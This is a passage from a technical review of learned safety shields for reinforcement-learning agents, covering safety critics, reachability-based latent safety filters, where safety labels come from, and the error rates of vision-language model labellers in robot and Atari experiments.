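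After an override, *Recovery RL* trains its critic on the action the agent took, but trains the task policy on the action that policy proposed, paired with the outcome of the recovery action. The task policy thus learns what happens when it steers towards danger with the shield on. Without this relabelling, its agents rarely completed the block task. In the Safety Gym tests of approximate model-based shielding, the task policy trained without a shield and kept steering into the hazard.

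*Recovery RL* reports the ratio of successes to violations, after adding one to each count. In six simulated tasks, its method's ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's. On a real surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it was three times as high, although this test had only two comparison methods and three runs of each. The ratio does not show the absolute numbers, so 20 successes with one violation score about the same as 200 successes with 18. In the block task, however, *Recovery RL* also had the most successes and the fewest violations.

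That result depended on a recovery policy that plans with a learned model of the dynamics. Without such a model, the recovery policy did much worse in both block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic. The critic replaced look-ahead in deciding when to intervene, but the recovery policy still used look-ahead to choose actions. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so detecting the danger was often not enough to avoid it.

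### Overestimating the risk on purpose

A critic that has seen few failures can easily underestimate the risk of an unfamiliar action. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) add a term to the training loss that raises the risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the stored data. The two effects roughly cancel when the policy repeats what it did before, but the estimate stays high when it tries something new. Goodall and Belardinelli made the opposite choice, using the lower of two critics' values to avoid needless interventions.

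The method needs only a signal that marks each failure, not a practice task or recorded violations, so the agent has to fail a few times before the critic is useful. Before each step, the agent samples 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that risk is above the threshold.

In five simulated tasks, including pushing a block and walking on four legs, the method led to up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, the agent failed quite a few times early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate.

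Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the probability of failure after each policy update. One of its terms is

√(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where δ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and ε_C is the largest average change in risk, over all states, that results from letting the new policy choose the next action. With the common settings γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this term is about 1,400 times ε_C. A change in risk of 0.001 would then push the bound above 1, where it says nothing, unless the critic's overestimate is large enough to offset it.

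### A table of past mistakes

A neural network trained on past mistakes can still misclassify one as safe and let the agent repeat it. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) therefore stores mistakes in a table. When an action proves catastrophic, the agent records the action and the state, and the shield blocks that action in that state from then on. If the shield blocks every action in a state, a default policy takes over.

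They tested this in a grid world where lava covers some tiles in about 6 per cent of episodes. The agent cannot see the lava, but receives a code that identifies the layout. The agent with the table never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. The agent with the table was also the only one that reliably found the best route. Two cautious agents made fewer mistakes, but only because they hardly moved. When ten agents shared a table, they learned the best route about ten times as fast as agents with separate tables.

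The test suits a table because lava on one tile gives no information about lava on another, so an algorithm that generalises has no advantage. On a real road, a car with such a table would have to make each slightly different mistake once before it could avoid it. Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge three strong assumptions: the states are discrete, the mistakes fit in memory, and the agent receives a label immediately after each catastrophic action.

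That label can be hard to provide. On the conveyor belt, the mistake is stepping onto the belt, eight steps before the acid. A table that recorded only the last move would block that move, but by then the robot could no longer escape. The researchers suggest that experts could trace the cause of an accident, as they do in aviation, or that a simulator could run backwards from it. The sequence of events would still need to be analysed, but after the accident instead of before it.

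### Reachability inside a world model

The critics in the 2020 papers estimate what will happen under the policy in use. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, determines whether any policy could still avoid a failure. It is a continuous-system counterpart of the winning region, and engineers traditionally compute it from equations of motion. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) approximate it in a learned world model and call the resulting shield a latent safety filter.

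A classifier gives every latent state z a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state is a failure. The value of a state is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of E[V(z′)] }.

The maximum selects the action with the highest value, and the minimum keeps the lowest safety margin along the way. In a world model without randomness, V(z) is therefore the lowest margin the robot would reach from z if it acted as safely as possible. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. V is a margin, not a probability, so a designer cannot compare it directly with a permitted risk.

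For training, the researchers add a discount factor:

V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }.

This makes the calculation converge but reduces the effect of distant dangers. If the margin is 1 on the conveyor belt and −1 in the acid, a cell k steps from the acid has value 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, this is positive from seven steps away, so the start of an eight-step belt would look safe. A threshold above zero can correct for this. With a threshold of 0.3, which the researchers used on a real robot, the filter would intervene up to nine steps from the acid.

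The long look-ahead takes place during training, when the filter and its backup policy learn from futures generated by the world model. At run time, the world model predicts only the next latent state. If that state's value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action that leads to the highest value.

### Tests on a car and a robot arm

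The researchers first tested the filter on a simulated car, for which they could compute exactly whether a perfect controller could avoid an obstacle from a given starting state. They chose 250 states from which it could. The backup policy, which worked from images, avoided the obstacle from 240 of them, and a backup policy with access to the car's true state avoided it from 246.

Nakamura and colleagues next compared their filter with a safety critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues, which they trained in the same world model. Each method had 50 attempts at using a simulated robot arm to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over.

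| Filter | Success without violation | Violation | Safe but unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The stricter critic and the latent safety filter had almost the same number of violations, 11 and 10, but the critic kept the robot from finishing most of its attempts. The more lenient critic had 14 violations, and the difference between that and the latent filter's 10 could easily be due to chance. The researchers tried only two thresholds for the critic, so a value in between might have done better than either.

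They then tested a real robot arm, which had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded attempts: 1,000 with random movements, 150 with safe grasps and 150 with spills. They labelled the failures by hand. They also deliberately trained an unsafe task policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was secretly sealed.

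Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts, often most of the bag. With the filter, it did so in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 attempts with or without it. When a person controlled the arm, the filter stopped sharp upward pulls, slowed sideways movements and left safe grasps alone.

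One filter could serve all three because its values do not depend on what proposes the actions. But it intervenes only at the last moment and then steers away from danger as hard as it can, regardless of the task. The researchers list this as a limitation.

### Unfamiliar states and new requirements

Gaps in the training data can make a latent safety filter too cautious or too lenient. When a car's world model had no data on right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. A filter also can't protect a robot from failures that the world model can't predict, so the training data must include some unsafe examples.

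The Skittles filter worked with bags in new colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills with two of the three kinds of M&M's bag tested, which were stiffer and held sweets of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues think that the encoder captured the similarity between the bags, but that the transition model could not predict how the new ones would move. In each of these tests, the robot replayed one recorded unsafe movement, so the tests cover only a small part of what could go wrong.

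UNISafe, the method in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, counts unfamiliar transitions as failures by changing the margin to

min{ ℓ(z), κ · (ε − u) },

where u is the disagreement between the networks in its ensemble, ε is the permitted disagreement, and κ sets the scale. The margin is negative if either the state is a known failure or the prediction is too uncertain, and the recursion carries this negative value back to earlier states, so the robot can turn away in time. The price may be extra caution, for instance with a harmless bag in a new colour.

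Each filter also has a fixed definition of failure, so a new requirement normally means training a new value function. Nakamura and colleagues list this as a limitation. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids it by training one filter for many requirements. During training, any recorded image can serve as the situation to avoid, and latent states similar enough to it count as failures. At run time, the user supplies an image of what the robot must avoid.

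None of these filters guarantees safety in the real environment. Errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine, and Nakamura and colleagues have not worked out how. Mootz and colleagues point out that even a proof of safety for the latent state would not automatically apply to the real system.

### What a single number leaves out

A critic is much faster at run time than a shield that simulates complete futures. The shield in *RECREG* simulates 15,360 steps before each action, while a critic needs one network evaluation per candidate action. But a stand-alone critic combines the effects of the environment, the requirement and the policy in one number, which may be wrong if the task policy changes. A shield with a world model can simulate futures under the new policy immediately.

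A learned critic rates an action's danger as a single number, and an engineer cannot tell from that number why the shield overrode the action. A rating of 0.3 could result from an obstacle, a slippery floor or a lack of data. With latent shielding, the engineer can decode the imagined futures into images and look for the predicted accident.

Those images are only as reliable as the world model's predictions. In the UNISafe example where the imagined robot jumps out of a failure region, an engineer who looked only at the last image would have concluded that the route was harmless. Someone who watches the whole imagined sequence can see the jump, whereas a critic's wrong estimate of 0.01 looks the same as a correct one.

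## Where do the safety labels and the first unsafe examples come from?

A learned shield needs no abstraction, but it must be given a signal that indicates when a violation has occurred and some violations to learn from. He and colleagues compare the signal to a second, binary reward that concerns only safety. They consider this a weaker assumption than an abstraction, because the labelling function only has to classify the current state, not predict what may follow. But the world model, the critic and the backup policy all learn from these labels, so any error in the labels carries over to them.

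### Labels for the Atari games

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues wrote their 43 safety properties by hand and call the choice "highly subjective". One property treats every failure to score a strike in Bowling as unsafe.

The console's memory seems the obvious source for labels, since it holds almost the whole state of the game. But the researchers found it difficult to interpret, even for simple properties. Only the score and the number of lives come from memory, because the software that connects agents to the emulator already reads them from two fixed addresses. The labelling functions therefore work in three ways:

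- Lives: a state is unsafe if the life counter has just dropped.
- Score: in Boxing, a player is knocked out after 100 hits and loses a point for each, so the function adds up the lost points and reports a violation at −100.
- Pixels: in Assault, overheating costs a life just as a laser hit does, so the life counter cannot separate the two. The function instead checks the colours at certain places on the screen. Labels of this kind took by far the most work and are the most prone to mistakes.

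For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli first used this rule:

(surface ⇒ (diver ∧ low-oxygen) ∨ very-low-oxygen ∨ six-divers) ∧ ¬out-of-oxygen ∧ ¬hit

The submarine may surface if it has a diver on board and its oxygen is low (below 16), if it has six divers, or if its oxygen is very low (below 4). It must never run out of oxygen or be hit.

Parts of this rule are more about good play than preventing harm. Surfacing with one diver and plenty of oxygen counts as a violation because it makes the game unnecessarily hard. Surfacing with very little oxygen and no diver is allowed, although it costs the player a life. In their next paper, Goodall and Belardinelli shortened the first part to "surface ⇒ diver", which reverses both judgements, so the violation counts in the two papers are not comparable.

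At every training step, the agent receives the labels together with the image and the reward. The cost predictor learns from these labels, and its predictions replace them in imagined futures. The shield can work without the labelling function after training, so a designer could produce the training labels with extra cameras or human reviewers that would be too expensive to keep using.

### Labels for a physical system

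A contact sensor can detect a collision, and a force sensor can detect that a robot is pushing too hard. Labels from these sensors are usually reliable but come late. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) describes the same problem in simulators, where cost signals almost always begin only after a collision has started. A critic can still learn to recognise the states that lead up to a collision, but only after the agent has collided.

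Simple sensors can't detect many harms. For the robot that handled an open bag of Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues labelled images of spills by hand, then trained a small classifier on them to do the labelling. This works if people can see the harm in a recording.

Expert demonstrations need no labels, but they don't show which of the expert's choices were made for safety. An expert may walk around a patch of floor because it is slippery, or simply because it is not on the way. Inverse constraint learning tries to distinguish these cases by looking for higher-reward routes that the expert did not take. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that such methods assume the task's reward is known. Related methods that learn from people's preferences need separate labels for the task and for safety.

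*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) learns a constraint from expert demonstrations and tests it on a simulated pendulum that has to stay upright. An earlier method created "unsafe" examples by applying actions to the expert's states, but many of these examples were safe. The learned constraint correctly marked most failure states. It also marked states from which failure was unavoidable, which a collision sensor would not do. However, the researchers judged the accuracy by eye, and the result depended heavily on a setting that controls how the method divides its training data.

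### Missed violations and false alarms

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could label harms that people can describe but sensors cannot measure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested eleven such models on images of a simulated robot arm. Each question named one or more objects that the robot had to avoid, and touching, moving, tilting or otherwise disturbing any of them counted as a violation. Half of the 500 test images showed a violation.

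A labeller can miss a violation by labelling an unsafe state as safe, or raise a false alarm by labelling a safe state as unsafe. The table shows the rates of both errors for five of the models.

| Model | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 43.6% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.2% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.8% | 5.2% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 14.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100% | 0% |

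Gemini had the highest overall accuracy, at 75.8 per cent, but missed almost half of the violations. Part of the difficulty may be that a single image does not show where an object was before. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50 per cent by never reporting a violation. If a robot violated the requirement in one image out of 100, never reporting a violation would score 99 per cent. In 10,000 images from that robot, Gemini would find 56 of the 100 violations and raise about 475 false alarms.

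Papers differ in what they call a "false positive". *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses the term for an unsafe action that its critic classified as safe, while many other papers use it for a safe action classified as unsafe. The critic in the 2026 paper classified a "non-negligible fraction" of unsafe actions as safe.

Missed violations and false alarms can each disable a shield. Suppose Gemini's errors occurred at random and its labels were used for approximate model-based shielding, where a violation has a cost of 10 and an imagined future counts as safe if its total cost is below 9.17. A cost predictor that learns the average label would give a real violation a cost of only 5.6, so a future with a one-step violation could pass. The chance of getting through 100 safe steps without a false alarm is below 1 per cent,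 so the critics would learn to predict that a violation is always near. Even a state with no danger would have a value of about 9.4, which is above the threshold, so the shield would reject every action. In practice the errors probably depend on what the image shows, so the shield would miss some hazards and block some harmless situations.

Tabbara and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet reliable enough to define failures for a shield, and trained theirs with exact distances from the simulator. Even with these accurate labels, a shield that worked from camera images in a pick-and-place task reduced the share of episodes with a collision only from 76 to 46 per cent, and the share of tasks the robot completed fell from 100 to 40 per cent.

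Others do train with labels from such models. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses a vision-language model to score safety against written criteria, and reports 57 per cent lower safety costs than SafeVLA, an earlier training method. ShieldVLA also includes a new kind of critic, so this figure does not show how accurate the scores are.

A vision-language model's output might also signal a collision before it happens. CLIP, for example, measures how well an image matches a text. *Seeing Before Colliding* presents a simulated racing run in which CLIP's danger score rose several steps before the collision. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) also used CLIP and found fewer catastrophes under some conditions, but no evidence that the signal anticipated collisions. It adds that an agent can lower its safety cost just by making less progress on its task.

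A designer can limit the share of violations the labeller misses by calibrating it. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) does this with conformal prediction, calibrating only on images of violations that were held back from training. The standard rule for conformal prediction requires at least 19 such images for a limit of 5 per cent and at least 99 for a limit of 1 per cent, so someone must record violations before the labeller can be trusted to find them.

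### Why a new shield protects so little

A shield learned from scratch starts with no recorded examples. He et al. collect their first episodes with a policy that acts at random. Goodall and Belardinelli also train every component from scratch. They suggest starting with recorded or expert data, but do not test this. Latent shielding switches the shield on later in training, which leaves the agent unprotected until then.

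Complete protection also leaves the agent without unsafe examples to learn from. In the grid world, an exact simulator kept the agent out of every red square, so the agent's world model was trained without any violations and would have been a poor replacement for the simulator.

The remedies either provide information about danger in advance or prevent harm while the agent gathers that information. They differ mainly in what someone must know or have beforehand.

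### Recorded accidents and safe demonstrations

Logged data can supply unsafe examples only if accidents have already happened in similar situations and someone recorded the actions that led to them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* recorded 720 attempts with a real robot for its Jenga experiment. The tower collapsed in 90 of them, but those collapses still left out most of the ways it can fall.

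One experiment measured the value of recorded failures in a simulated task where a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. The full data set had 3,000 safe and unsafe attempts, and each shield was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

| Training data and definition of failure | Failed | Succeeded | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Successes only; anything unfamiliar counts as failure | 28% | 71% | 1% |
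| Successes and failures; only known failures count | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Successes and failures; known failures and anything unfamiliar count | 20% | 72% | 8% |

The recorded failures helped most when the shield also avoided unfamiliar transitions. Even then, the robot failed in one attempt out of five.

Expert demonstrations usually contain no accidents, so a shield that learns from them has to treat anything the expert did not do as dangerous. This assumes that the demonstrations cover everything the agent will need to do. The same researchers tested the approach on a simulated car, using 1,000 drives that never entered a forbidden zone. The shield missed 5 per cent of the unsafe states and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the safe ones. When the researchers loosened its limit on unfamiliar transitions, it missed 57 per cent of the unsafe states.

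This approach suited the car's task because the data stopped exactly where the forbidden zone began. In the block task, many unfamiliar movements are harmless and some dangerous movements resemble successful ones, and learning from successes alone left the failure rate at 28 per cent.

### Practice, caution and supervision

Pre-training in a rough simulator lets the agent have its first accidents where they do no damage. The simulator may get the details wrong, but it must include the hazard. For example, a robot that practises with a wheelchair fixed to the floor cannot learn that the chair tips over. In the closest experiment, by Srinivasan and colleagues, a four-legged robot fell less often at a faster gait after practising a slow one. Both stages were simulated, so the experiment shows that knowledge of danger can carry over to a harder task, but it did not test whether that knowledge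 carries over to hardware.

A cautious hand-written controller, such as one that brakes a car, can protect the agent from the first step, but the designer has to know when braking still works. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if it can slow by 5 metres per second every second, so a controller that brakes 50 metres before an obstacle is safe. On ice, where the car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, it needs 200 metres. The controller also keeps collisions out of the data, so the learned shield may never be good enough to replace it.

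A teacher, either a person or a program, can watch the agent, stop it just before an accident and put it back in a safe state. Each stop gives the agent a label for a near miss without the damage. This assumes that the teacher recognises the danger in time and can always intervene. The shield will also learn the teacher's safety margin rather than where the real danger begins. If the teacher always stops a robot 10 centimetres from an edge, the data contain no falls and can't show how much closer the robot could safely go.

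Supervision also takes a lot of time. At ten steps per second, a teacher would need about 28 hours to supervise one million steps, the length of the shorter Safety Gym runs. Ten million steps would take more than 11 days without a break.

### Which harms an agent can learn from

Learning from violations is acceptable if the harm is minor, reversible and quick to appear. Losing a life in an Atari game does no real harm. Someone can rebuild a Jenga tower or sweep up spilled sweets, so researchers could use 90 collapses and 150 spills to train a shield.

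He et al. give permanent damage to the agent's hardware as an example of what a robot should never cause, but a laboratory may accept a few broken grippers if it sets a limit in advance. It should not expect the number to be small, since even the agent with the fewest violations in the Safety Gym tests of approximate model-based shielding committed more than 9,000 in a million frames.

When a violation could cause serious injury or death, the shield cannot be learned from the agent's own violations. Even one would be unacceptable, and learning a shield from scratch usually takes several. The examples then have to come from records of past accidents, simulation, or staged tests with a stand-in such as a dummy pedestrian. If none of these is available, the designer has to describe the danger by hand.

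Delayed harm is also hard to learn from, even if each instance is mild. A robot that slightly overloads a joint with every lift may do so thousands of times before the joint fails and produces the first label. Examples of rare harm take a long time to collect. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of operation, a single robot would need about 190,000 hours, or almost 22 years, to collect the 19 examples needed to calibrate a labeller.
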